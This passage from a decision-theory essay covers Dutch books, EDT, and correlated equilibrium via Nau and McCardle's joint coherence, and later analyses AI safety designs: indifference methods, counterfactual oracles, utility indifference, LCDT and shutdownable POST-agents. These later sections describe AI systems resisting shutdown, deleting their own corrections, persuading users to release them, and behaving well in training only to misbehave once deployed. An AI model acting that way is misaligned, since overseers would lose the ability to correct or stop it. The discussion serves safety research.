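The EDT agent goes wrong by counting the bet it makes in the black room only in the sequences that also contain a white room, where that bet wins. It has ruled out "black, grey", the only sequence in which accepting in a black room loses money. Before the experiment, accepting the second bet whenever it is offered has an expected value of 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3, so no sensible plan would include it. The earlier argument that an EDT agent keeps to its plans does not apply here, because it depends on the assumptions that the agent doesn't forget and that each act is evidence only about its own situation.

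An EDT agent could escape the argument by refusing to treat its choice in one room as evidence about its choice in the other. Conitzer finds this unattractive because if we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of some relevant difference. The argument also does not require a perfect link between the rooms. If accepting in the white room instead of refusing raises the agent's credence that it accepts in the black room by d, the second bet is worth 2/3 × (9 + 9d) − 8, which is positive whenever d > 1/3.

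Later work has nevertheless used the restriction. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies a form of EDT in which an agent considering a different choice assumes it would make the same change wherever it has the same information, while its other choices would stay the same. This form avoids the loss by ignoring evidence that EDT is supposed to take into account.

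Thirders who follow EDT can choose against the better plan even without coloured rooms. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an example in which choosing "left" pays 5 on heads, and choosing "right" pays 2 at each waking on tails. Beforehand, always choosing left is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.50 and always choosing right is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. On waking, the agent values left at 1/3 × 5 = 1.67 and right at 2/3 × 4 = 2.67, so it chooses right. It counts the second waking twice, once in its credence and once in the payoff.

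Conitzer considers his Dutch book a serious objection to EDT but notes that it does not seem to apply when an act is evidence about a predictor or a gene instead of about the agent's other choices. An evidential theorist might therefore adopt a version of EDT restricted to those cases, though it is unclear how to state one. The loss does not depend on forgetting. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two women who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes whenever the original Beauty would wake in a white room, and the other whenever she would wake in a black room. If both follow EDT and cannot communicate, each accepts the second bet on the assumption that the other would too, and their account loses 2 in every case.

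## Testing several players at once

The bookmaker who takes 2 from the two women's account has to trade with both of them. Game theory studies decisions like theirs, in which one person's payoff depends on another's choice. For each player, the other players' moves are the uncertain states. Nau and McCardle (1990) extended de Finetti's test to these decisions in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*. Their bookmaker is an outside observer who bets with all the players at once and looks for a riskless profit from the group.

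### Bets that players can afford to offer

Suppose Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right, and neither sees the other's choice. De Finetti would ask Row for a price at which she would buy or sell a ticket on Left. According to Nau, she has reason to refuse because the price might reveal too much of what she believes and let others exploit her. She may also learn something before play begins that changes her price. She would not want to trade at the old price, and publishing the new one could give away her move.

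A ticket on her own move is no better, because it would reveal her intentions and nobody would want to take the other side of a bet she can win at will.

Row can offer a bet on Column's move that is void unless she plays Top. The offer shows what she would have to believe about Column for Top to be worth playing, but not whether she believes it.

Nau and McCardle derive these bets from the payoffs of the game. Suppose Top pays Row a against Left and b against Right, and Bottom pays her c and d. The payoffs are in money, and she values each unit equally. If she chooses Top over Bottom, she evidently prefers Top's payoffs, given what she then believes about Column. So she should accept a small bet, conditional on her playing Top, with payoffs proportional to a − c if Column plays Left and b − d if Column plays Right. In general, a player who chooses move j over move k is committed to accepting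 a bet, conditional on j, that pays j's payoffs minus k's.

With a′, b′, c′ and d′ for Column's payoffs in the same four outcomes, the players' bets are:

| Bet | Top, Left | Top, Right | Bottom, Left | Bottom, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row: Top over Bottom | a − c | b − d | 0 | 0 |
| Row: Bottom over Top | 0 | 0 | c − a | d − b |
| Column: Left over Right | a′ − b′ | 0 | c′ − d′ | 0 |
| Column: Right over Left | 0 | b′ − a′ | 0 | d′ − c′ |

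The observer decides how many small units of each bet to take. Nau and McCardle imagine that the observer writes these amounts down and gives each player one sealed envelope per move. After the game, each player opens only the envelope for the move they made.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma each player can cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The implied bets are:

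| Bet | Both cooperate | Only Row cooperates | Only Column cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row: cooperate over defect | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row: defect over cooperate | 0 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Column: cooperate over defect | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Column: defect over cooperate | 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| One unit of each cooperation bet | −4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The observer takes the two cooperation bets and leaves the others alone. He then profits whenever someone cooperates and breaks even if both defect.

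An outcome is jointly coherent if no combination of the players' bets lets the observer win money in that outcome without risking a loss in any other. In this game, only mutual defection is jointly coherent.

The observer's combination is a weak Dutch book, which for a single agent was only a reason to ask further questions. Nau and McCardle treat it more severely here because the players bring about the outcome themselves. They hold the players responsible for their moves, not for accepting the bets. If the players reach a losing outcome, they have let the observer take their money when a different set of moves would have avoided the loss.

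However, the betting loss is a poor measure of how well the players did. If each betting unit is a hundredth of a unit in the table, a pair who both cooperate loses 0.04 in bets but still ends up with a total of 5.96, compared with 2 if both defect.

Nau explains in *Coherent Cooperation* (2006) why the test misses this. Each bet compares a player's own moves while holding the other player's move fixed, so whatever the player gains from the other's cooperation cancels out. In his example, a dilemma with a payoff of 4 in place of 3, each cooperation bet pays −1 whatever the other player does. The bets are the same in a game where both players get 0 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 2 if both defect. An observer who sees only the bets therefore cannot tell the dilemma from a game in which both players do best when both defect.

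Nau's remedy lets each player submit, along with a move, an agreement to accept the cooperative result if the other player also agrees. If either withholds agreement, their moves determine the payoffs. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, if both players agree and name "defect" as their fallback, each gets 3. A player who withdrew would get at most 1, so this outcome is jointly coherent. Mutual defection without an agreement is also jointly coherent, so the test permits cooperation but does not require it.

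### What choosing a move reveals

The observer's profit depends on Row accepting a bet that she can only lose. Nau and McCardle assume that she accepts it because, by cooperating, she shows that she prefers the payoffs of cooperating to those of defecting, given the same beliefs about Column in both cases.

A player who follows EDT can cooperate without having that preference. Suppose Row thinks Column reasons as she does and will match her move with probability 0.9, whichever move she makes. Cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 to her, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so she cooperates. But she values a unit of the cooperation bet at 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−1) = −1.9, so she refuses it.

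The earlier formula for acts that change the probabilities explains the difference. The advantage of cooperating is 1.3, the sum of −1.9 from comparing payoffs state by state and +3.2 from the change in what Row expects Column to do. The implied bet includes only the −1.9. A commenter on the forum post *Other prespective on resolving the prisoner's dilemma* reasons as Row does. The commenter says that knowing the opponent's move is useless, because defecting is better either way, and that a player needs to find out whether the opponent will make the same move.

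A causal theorist will reply that Row should not count Column's similarity to her as a reason to cooperate, since her move does not affect his. That may be right, but then the argument against cooperating comes from CDT and not from the observer's profit. The bet never takes effect for a CDT player, who never cooperates in this game, and an EDT player who cooperates never agreed to it.

The Adversarial Offer shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose we treat the prediction as the other player's move and apply the same rule to a buyer who declines both boxes. He would have to accept two bets, one for declining over Box 1 and one for declining over Box 2:

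| Bet, if the buyer declines | Predicted Box 1 | Predicted Box 2 | Predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline over Box 1 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Decline over Box 2 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Both | −1 | −1 | −4 |

By this test, the buyer who declines loses money whatever the prediction was. But declining is the only way to avoid an expected loss to the seller, and an EDT buyer who declines would refuse both bets.

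Nau adds in a footnote that choosing j shows a preference for j over k only if the player has precise beliefs by the time she moves. A player who judges acts by their worst expected value over a set of probabilities may choose j without being willing to exchange k's payoffs for j's. Nau's players do not yet have precise beliefs when they make their offers, but they expect to have them when they play.

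### Why some outcome is always safe

Even if the players accept the implied bets, the observer cannot profit from every outcome. Suppose he takes x units of Row's bet on Top over Bottom and y units of her bet on Bottom over Top, which reverses the payoffs of the first. If she plays Top with probability y / (x + y), her expected trades in the two directions cancel, so her expected result is zero whatever Column does. For example, if x = 3 and y = 1, she plays Top with probability 0.25 and expects to trade 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 units in one direction and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 units in the other.

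Column can choose probabilities for his moves in the same way, and the pair's expected total is then zero. If the observer's bets lost the players money in every outcome, that total would be negative. At least one outcome must therefore be jointly coherent.

For a player with more than two moves, suitable probabilities can be found using a Markov chain, a random process that steps from one move to another at fixed rates. At the chain's long-run probabilities, as much probability flows into each move as out of it, so the player's expected trades cancel.

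So the bets never guarantee a loss before play, but they can lead to a loss in some outcomes. The players do not need to know which bets the observer has taken, because a single combination of bets wins for the observer in every jointly incoherent outcome.

### The link with correlated equilibrium

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. Suppose a mediator randomly draws a combination of moves, one for each player, from a distribution that all the players know, and privately tells each player their own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by disobeying while the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' moves are independent, so a player learns nothing about the others' moves from their own instruction.

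Let π(s) be the probability of outcome s. Obeying must be at least as good as switching for every move j that a player might be told to make and every alternative k:

Σ π(s) × [u(j, s) − u(k, s)] ≥ 0,

where the sum covers the outcomes in which the mediator tells her to play j. Here u(j, s) is what she gets from j if the others play as in s, and u(k, s) is what she gets from k.

The bracket is the payoff of the implied bet, so a distribution is a correlated equilibrium exactly when every implied bet has an expected value of at least zero. Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability.

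The proof follows that of de Finetti's theorem. If a correlated equilibrium gives outcome d positive probability, every combination of the bets has an expected value of at least zero for the players, so any combination that loses them money in d must make them money in another outcome.

The converse follows from a version of the same linear programming result, known as linear duality. Either there are amounts of the bets that never gain the players money and lose them money in d, or there is a probability distribution that gives d positive probability and every bet an expected value of at least zero, but not both. If the observer cannot find such amounts, the distribution exists, and it is a correlated equilibrium.

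The correlation here differs from the kind that leads an EDT player to cooperate. Suppose a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma tosses a coin and tells both players to cooperate on heads and defect on tails. Row hears "cooperate" and concludes that Column has heard it too. She expects him to cooperate even if she disobeys, so she defects to get 5 instead of 3. She treats the instruction as evidence about what Column will do, but doesn't treat her own decision to disobey as such evidence.

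### Players who hope to outguess each other

Joint coherence can rule out moves that look reasonable to each player alone. Nau and McCardle borrow this game from the economist Douglas Bernheim, with Row's payoff given first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Row would play Top if she expected Column to play Right. Column would play Right if he expected Bottom, Row would play Bottom if she expected Left, and Column would play Left if he expected Top. Each of these four moves is a best response to another, so each player can defend either of their own two with coherent beliefs.

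But the only jointly coherent outcome is Middle and Centre. The observer takes one unit of every bet in which a player chooses a corner move (Top, Bottom, Left or Right) over either alternative. At Top and Left, Row's bets return (0 − 5) + (0 − 7) = −12, and Column's return (7 − 5) + (7 − 0) = 9. The observer therefore wins 3, as he does in the other three corners. If only one player makes a corner move, the observer wins 1.

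At Top and Left, Row has bet that Column would play Right, and Column has bet that Row would play Top. The observer profits because they disagree, just as he could by buying a ticket on Juniper from one bettor at 0.40 and selling it to another at 0.60. Neither bettor has put two values on the same thing, the fault Armendt found in a Dutch book. Nau answers that everyone can see all the offers. If the observer can take the players' money through these offers, "the players have behaved irrationally as a group".

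That standard requires the players to act as if they shared one probability distribution over outcomes. Game theorists often assume such a distribution at the outset, as Aumann did in 1987 when he argued that rational play amounts to correlated equilibrium. Nau and McCardle instead derive it from the absence of a riskless profit. Their derivation is an advance if one already wants players to agree, but it gives players little reason to agree, since a player may fail the test only because another player has different beliefs.

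### Better results with a mediator

Nau uses a different three-by-three game to show what correlation can achieve:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability 1/3, so all nine outcomes are equally likely and each player's expected payoff is 1. No correlated equilibrium gives either player less.

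Now let a mediator roll a die to select one of the six outcomes that pay something, and tell each player privately what to play. Each player then expects (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. To see whether Row would obey, suppose the mediator tells her to play Bottom. Column must have heard Left or Centre, with equal probability, and her expected payoffs are:

- Bottom: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.
- Top: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.
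- Middle: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

She obeys, and the same reasoning applies to her other moves and to Column. The conditional bets lead to the same conclusion. Given Bottom, her bet on Bottom over Top pays +2 on Left and −1 on Centre, so its expected value is 0.5.

The observer would lose this information if he asked Row for unconditional prices. A ticket on Left is worth 1/3 to her before she hears from the mediator. It is worth 1/2 if it is void unless she plays Bottom, and nothing if it is void unless she plays Top. In a footnote, Nau and McCardle say that requiring unconditional probabilities would implicitly impose Nash equilibrium. A player who prices Left the same whatever she does treats Column's move as independent of hers.

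Joint coherence does not rule out any outcome in this game, because the Nash equilibrium gives every outcome positive probability, including the three that pay nobody anything. It still limits how likely the outcomes can be, because the players' probabilities must form a correlated equilibrium.

Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, treats the whole set of correlated equilibria as the solution of a game. The book's main illustration is the battle of the sexes, in which a couple would rather go out together but prefer different events. In Nau's version, the two get 2 and 1 at one event, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they go to different events. In the Nash equilibrium where they randomise separately, each gets 2/3 on average. If they toss one coin to choose the event, which is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, each gets 1.5 on average.

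Common knowledge of the bets does not require the couple to toss a coin, but they can narrow the set of solutions with further conditional bets. For example, each could offer to bet at a probability of 1 that, whichever event they attend, the other will be there too. These bets would rule out missing each other. Nau's book also gives linear programs, solvable in a spreadsheet, that search for either the supporting probabilities or the observer's riskless profit.

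In *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, Nau (1992) extends the method to players who are unsure of each other's characteristics as well as each other's moves. The riskless-profit test again leads to correlated solutions instead of independent ones.

### When losing makes money more valuable

So far the players have valued every unit of money equally. A risk-averse player values an extra unit more after a loss than after a win, and the game itself may cause the loss. As with the ticket that served as insurance, making the bets tiny does not solve this problem.

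In matching pennies, Row and Column each show one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the sides match and loses 1 to him if they differ. For players who value money equally in every outcome, the only correlated equilibrium makes all four outcomes equally likely. After scaling, Row's bet on heads over tails pays +1 if Column shows heads and −1 if he shows tails, so to accept it she must assign a probability of at least 1/2 to Column showing heads.

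Now suppose that money is worth twice as much to a player who has just lost 1 as to one who has just won 1. Nau converts the implied bets from utility into money by dividing each payoff by the value of money in that outcome. Row's bet on heads becomes +1 if Column shows heads and −0.5 if he shows tails. The smaller loss hurts her as much as the gain helps, because it comes when money is worth double. The observer can now infer only that

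P(heads) × 1 − P(tails) × 0.5 ≥ 0,

so the probability of heads, given that she shows heads, need only be at least 1/3.

The probabilities in this inequality are risk-neutral probabilities. An agent's risk-neutral probability for a state is her credence in that state multiplied by the value to her of an extra unit of money there, rescaled so that the probabilities for all states add up to 1. The insurance ticket's price of 0.75 was a risk-neutral probability, while the agent's credence was 0.6. If Row's credence in a match is 0.5, her risk-neutral probability of a match is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1/3.

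If the players are risk-averse, an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some risk-neutral equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is a distribution of risk-neutral probabilities that gives every converted bet an expected value of at least zero. Nau proves that these equilibria include all the correlated equilibria the same game would have if the players valued an extra dollar equally in every outcome. In matching pennies, risk aversion expands the single equilibrium into a range of equilibria, although players who knew each other's utilities would still have only one. Risk aversion therefore makes the bets less informative about how the players will act.

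Correlated play also has an advantage in other models of risk. Brautbar, Kearns and Syed, in *Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts*, prove that every game has a risk-sensitive correlated equilibrium. But apart from a class of degenerate cases, a two-player game has a risk-sensitive Nash equilibrium only if it has a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. They attribute this difference to whether the players randomise privately or a third party randomises for them.

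Risk-averse players may also gain from betting on the game itself. In matching pennies, with a credence of 0.5 in a match, Row would pay up to 2/3 per unit for a small ticket on "the coins differ", which insures her against losing. Column would pay the same for a ticket on "the coins match". An observer who sells each player their ticket at 0.60 collects 1.20 and pays out 1, just as the bookmaker did with the rain bettor. But the rain bettor gave the same thing two different values, whereas Row and Column are each buying insurance at a price they find attractive.

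They could keep the 0.20 by insuring each other. Column would pay Row if the coins differed, and Row would pay Column if they matched. Nau notes that both players gain from such a bet at any stake up to 1. A stake of 1 cancels the game, which benefits both players because they are risk-averse and would rather not play matching pennies.

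## Judging an agent built to ignore some states

Once Row and Column have cancelled their game with a bet between themselves, neither wins or loses money however the coins fall. Each can ignore the coins and still believe that they are as likely to match as to differ. Some AI safety researchers want to build agents that similarly ignore certain possibilities, such as being switched off. They hope that an agent with no stake in a possibility will not try to prevent it. Whether such an agent is coherent depends on how it ignores those possibilities.

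### Three designs and two offers

Let Z be the states that the designers want the agent to ignore. They could build any of these agents:

- An indifferent agent believes that Z may happen, but its payoff in Z is the same whatever it does.
- A disbelieving agent gives Z probability zero for every purpose.
- A selective agent gives Z a positive probability when it forms beliefs and prices bets, but leaves Z out when it chooses how to act.

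If their acts cannot affect whether Z happens, all three agents pick whichever act does best outside Z, so they are hard to tell apart by watching them work. A bookmaker can distinguish them with two offers. Suppose Z has a probability of 0.2, which the indifferent and selective agents know. Before the agent acts, the bookmaker offers it a ticket for 1.90 that pays 10 in Z. Later, while the agent is choosing its act, he offers it 0.10 for a promise to pay him 10 in Z. He makes the second offer whether or not the agent bought the ticket.

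The selective agent values the ticket at 0.2 × 10 = 2 and buys it. It ignores Z when it chooses its act, so the promise seems to cost nothing and the agent takes the 0.10.

| | Z | Not Z |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing: buy the ticket for 1.90 | +8.10 | −1.90 |
| While choosing: take 0.10 and owe 10 in Z | −9.90 | +0.10 |
| Total | −1.80 | −1.80 |

This is the buy-and-resell device that Demski used against CDT, and foresight does not help here either. An agent that knows it will make the promise expects to lose 2 − 0.10 = 1.90 without the ticket but only 1.80 with it, so it still buys.

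The agent faces a sure loss only if it counts Z on some occasions and not on others. Buying a ticket is itself a choice, so an agent that left Z out of every choice would refuse the ticket and bet exactly like the disbelieving agent.

The disbelieving agent refuses the ticket at any price and accepts 0.10 to make the promise. It gains 0.10 outside Z and loses 9.90 in Z, so there is no sure loss. It would even make the promise for nothing, which exposes it to a weak Dutch book. At the true probability of 0.2, making the promise for 0.10 loses 1.90 on average. Ordinary evidence will not correct the agent's belief, because it cannot raise a probability of zero.

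The indifferent agent makes the same two decisions, but for a different reason. Its payoff in Z is fixed, so by its own standards it loses nothing there by making the promise, and it gains 0.10 outside Z. Whoever has to pay its debts will still be 9.90 poorer in Z, so its designers should not let it take on debt. If instead only the payoffs of the original decision are fixed, and side bets still count, the agent is like the spectator with a void ticket. It values 10 in Z at 2 on both occasions, so it buys the ticket and refuses to make the promise.

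*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves that the indifferent and disbelieving agents behave alike when they cannot change the probability of Z. The spectator could drop the "no race" column for the same reason. In the paper's coin-toss example, an agent that is certain of tails will bet against heads at any odds. So will an agent that thinks heads quite possible but whose reward is fixed if the coin lands heads.

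The two agents behave differently once they can influence Z. Suppose the fixed reward in Z is 0 and the expected reward outside Z is 5. Reducing the probability of Z from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the expected reward from 4 to 4.5, so the "indifferent" agent would give up as much as 0.5 in reward to make that change. If the fixed reward were 8, it would give up some reward to make Z more likely. The disbelieving agent would give up nothing to change the probability of Z in either case. Fixing the reward in Z makes an agent indifferent to what it does in Z, but not to whether Z happens, just as the steward's refund did not stop her from calling off the race on soft ground.

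### An oracle that is paid only for unread answers

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Its answers can still affect the world. If investors trust its forecasts, an oracle rewarded for accuracy can pick a forecast that will come true because people read it. A very capable one might persuade its readers to release the oracle.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a "counterfactual oracle" without this incentive. Occasionally, say 1% of the time, an erasure event hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 and only then read its answer.

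The oracle's reward is a bet on its forecast that is void unless the answer is erased. Like any such bet, it elicits a conditional estimate, here of what will happen given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle ignores the states in which people do read it, even if it gives them a probability of 0.99, because its reward in them is 0 whatever it answers. It is therefore an indifferent agent, and its reward exposes it to neither a sure loss nor a weak one. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a diagram of the oracle's incentives, in which the world where people read the answer has no effect on the reward.

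The drawback is that the oracle can be wrong about what happens once people read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, this oracle's correct answer is 6, but publishing that answer raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its answers would say 10.5, because publishing that forecast makes it true. The network's error fell to zero when its answers were erased but not when they were published, which Armstrong and O'Rourke accept as part of the design.

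The oracle must also have no control over the erasure. Suppose its reward is minus the squared error if its answer is erased and zero if the answer is read. Erasure can then lower its reward but never raise it, so the oracle would prefer to be read. If 10 were added to every erased score, an oracle that expected a squared error below 10 would prefer erasure.

The users can also spoil the design by putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure and reading its answer. The first oracle may foresee this, and it will then be rewarded for predicting a world in which people have read a forecast of 6, so it will answer nearly 7.8. The users also need a real result to compare with each erased answer. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, the users must test the treatment whenever the answer is erased.

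*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) changes the design so that erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to choose its answer. The bet's condition is then never met in the real world, so the forecast is never tested by an erasure. A bookmaker could exploit a system that planned with this model but traded on a more accurate one, but an oracle that only answers questions makes no such trades.

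### Compensating an agent for being changed

Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 that designers should make an agent's expected reward the same whether or not they shut it down. The idea, known as utility indifference, also applies to changing an agent's goal. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 8 if it keeps its present goal and 3 if its designers give it a new one. If they promise it a correction of 5 when the goal changes, it expects 8 either way, so it gains nothing by resisting the change or by bringing it about.

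In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a robot hands out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A human checks 1% of the attendees, and the robot loses 1 if it wrongly gave or refused one of them a wristband. Half of the attendees are old enough to drink, and appearance correctly indicates whether someone is old enough two times in three. Giving wristbands only to those who look old enough is worth −1/300 + 1/2, or about 0.50 per attendee. Giving one to everybody is worth 0.99, so the robot does that.

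A correction at the changeover from door to bar cancels out the robot's expected earnings at the bar, so only the penalties at the door still matter. These average 1/300 if the robot goes by appearance and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it goes by appearance. Later, it still serves anyone with a wristband.

The agent believes the change is coming but acts as if it were not. It will not pay 1 now for something that will be worth 10 under the new goal, because the correction would shrink by 10. For the same reason, it will take 0.10 now in return for a debt of 10 that matters only under the new goal. Nobody can turn this into a sure loss, since the agent never pays for the opposite bet, but it can start pursuing the new goal 10 in debt. Armstrong and O'Rourke list acting as if the change were unanticipated among the aims of the method, so they accept the lack of preparation. They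 also admit that the correction is not stable, because an agent that deleted it would expect to lose nothing. Leaving a small fraction of the new reward uncancelled would give the agent some reason to keep the correction.

The size of the compensation depends on when the designers measure what the agent is giving up. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that compensates an agent for shutting down with the reward it would expect if it reached the off button and kept running. Suppose that reward is 6, but the agent could expect 7 by a route that avoids the button. Compensation of 6 makes it willing to shut down at the button, but it will take the other route instead. The paper suggests setting the compensation to the reward the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether, which here is 7.

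Another method, modeled on the oracle's bet, is to reward the robot only for attendees whom a human checks. Checks happen by chance and the robot cannot affect them, so it treats everyone as if a check were certain. The other 99% of cases don't affect its reward, and it gives out wristbands and drinks only when it believes the person is old enough.

### Assuming that nobody will respond

Lonely CDT (LCDT), a variant of CDT that Evan Hubinger helped devise, is meant to produce agents that never deceive anyone. To deceive a person, an agent must expect its act to influence what the person does. An LCDT agent begins with an ordinary causal model, but when it chooses, it cuts every link through which its act would influence another agent's decision or its own later decisions. It replaces each link with a fixed probability based on what it expected to do before it started choosing.

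Suppose an agent that wants to misbehave does not know whether it is still being trained under an overseer or already in use. Misbehaving is worth 1 in training, where the overseer then stops it, and 4 once it is in use. A CDT agent may behave well to get through training. An LCDT agent assumes that its good behaviour cannot influence the overseer, so it has nothing to gain by waiting. It misbehaves at once, and the designers can correct it.

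Outside the moment of choice, the agent keeps an accurate model of how others respond to it. When choosing, it ignores the dependence of some states on its act, and Demski's device works on that omission too. Suppose a person will open a door if and only if the agent asks, an open door is worth 10, and the agent's credence that it will ask is 0.2. Given that it asks, the agent is sure of getting 10. But when it is choosing, it thinks the door will open with probability 0.2 whether it asks or not, so it values asking at 2.

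A bookmaker offers a contract that is void unless the agent asks. If the agent asks, the contract pays 8 if the door opens and costs 2 if it stays shut. Before the choice, the agent values the contract at 0.2 × 8 = 1.60 and buys it for 1.00. At the moment of choice, the contract is worth 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0 if the agent asks, and nothing if it doesn't. The agent sells it back for 0.50, so it loses 0.50 whether or not it asks. The defences of CDT also apply here, because the gap between the two valuations disappears if the agent is already certain that it will ask.

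Critics found a worse problem, which arises at the moment of choice. An LCDT agent that burns someone's kite must assume that this doesn't affect what the owner does next. It could therefore be 99% certain that the kite no longer exists and 80% certain that the owner is still flying it. If it bought tickets that each pay 1 on both claims at those prices, it would spend 1.79 and collect at most 1, which is a Dutch book at a single time. The critics add that nearly every act changes what somebody can do next, so an agent that thinks it influences nobody can hardly think it influences anything.

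Hubinger accepts the inconsistency because it arises only while the agent is choosing, and the agent learns about the world separately. He and his co-author also intend LCDT for a narrow job, imitating a person or some other system. If the agent's reward depends only on matching what a person does independently, there is no link to cut and LCDT agrees with CDT. That answer is reasonable for pure imitation but much weaker for an agent that acts in the world, because such an agent would do any amount of harm through other people's responses for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger expects training to expose such behaviour, but the designers would still need a way to get good behaviour from an agent that ignores most of its effects.

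### Ignoring how long one will run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of equal length, measured in steps before shutdown. Such an agent prefers a history with three coins to one with two if both are equally long. It has no preference between a short history and a long one, however many coins each contains. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward for training such agents.

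An agent with missing preferences seems vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it with less than it started with. An agent with a short history worth 5 might swap it for a long one, and then swap the long one for a short history worth 4. Thornley answers with resolute choice. The agent can refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up, so after giving up the history worth 5, it will not accept the one worth 4.

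In practice, an agent can seldom choose a length outright. Any act leaves some chance of each length, and Thornley argues that a competent agent must recognise this. He explicitly rejects the disbelieving design, because an agent that gave some length probability zero might bet the farm against that length for no gain. What his agent ignores is how likely each length is. In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow its shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

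| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists the shutdown, but Thornley's agent allows it, because allowing is better by 1 at each length and the agent will not give up payoff to shift probability between lengths. Under the earlier formula for acts that change the probabilities, resisting has an advantage of 0.6, which is −1 from comparing payoffs state by state and +1.6 from the shift in probability, but Thornley's agent ignores the +1.6.

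Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this agent to someone who argues that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail. The student who did not study made the same mistake. Thornley replies that the reasoning fails only for people who prefer one state to another, as the student prefers passing to failing. Thornley's agent does not prefer a late shutdown with 2 paperclips to an early one with 1, so it gains nothing by shifting probability from one to the other.

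The reply defends the agent's consistency, but not its value to the people who use it. Thorstad discusses experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game longer. Agents trained on Thornley's principle learned to play either length well and to choose between the lengths at random. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, such an agent collects about 50 on average instead of 100, and the shortfall grows without limit as the long game offers more. Thornley's agents are meant to give up this advantage, since an agent that wanted the longer game would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

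The basic rule doesn't rank two acts when each is better at a different length. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, which adds up an act's expected utilities at all the possible lengths without weighting them by their probabilities. Suppose investing pays 0 before an early shutdown and 3 before a late one, while taking a quick profit pays 1 in both cases. The sums are 3 and 2, so the agent invests. This is sensible in Thornley's example, where the chance of an early shutdown is 0.01. But the agent would also invest if that chance were 0.99, even though investing would then have an expected utility of only 0.03, compared with 1 for the quick profit.

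The stronger rule can also favour resistance if surviving is evidence of the agent's power. Suppose an agent that resists and survives can expect 10 paperclips instead of 2. The sums are 1 + 3 = 4 for allowing and 0 + 10 = 10 for resisting. Thornley thinks such cases will rarely matter, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent should resist with as little effort as possible. In his example, this raises its chance of surviving only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

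An agent that follows Neutrality+ passes the test with the two offers. If Z is an early shutdown and there are only two possible lengths, the agent bets as if both lengths were equally likely, whatever its credences. It would pay up to 5 for the ticket and would refuse to take 0.10 in return for owing 10. It overpays, judged by its own credences, but its prices at any one time are coherent.

The trouble comes when it learns something about the length. Suppose a warning appears with probability 0.9 if the shutdown will be early and 0.1 if it will be late. Before any warning, the agent's fair price for a ticket on early shutdown, void unless the warning appears, is 0.90, and its price for a ticket on the warning is 0.50. After a warning it again gives the two lengths equal weight, so it will sell a ticket on early shutdown for 0.50. Lewis's trades then produce a sure loss:

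| | Warning, early | Warning, late | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
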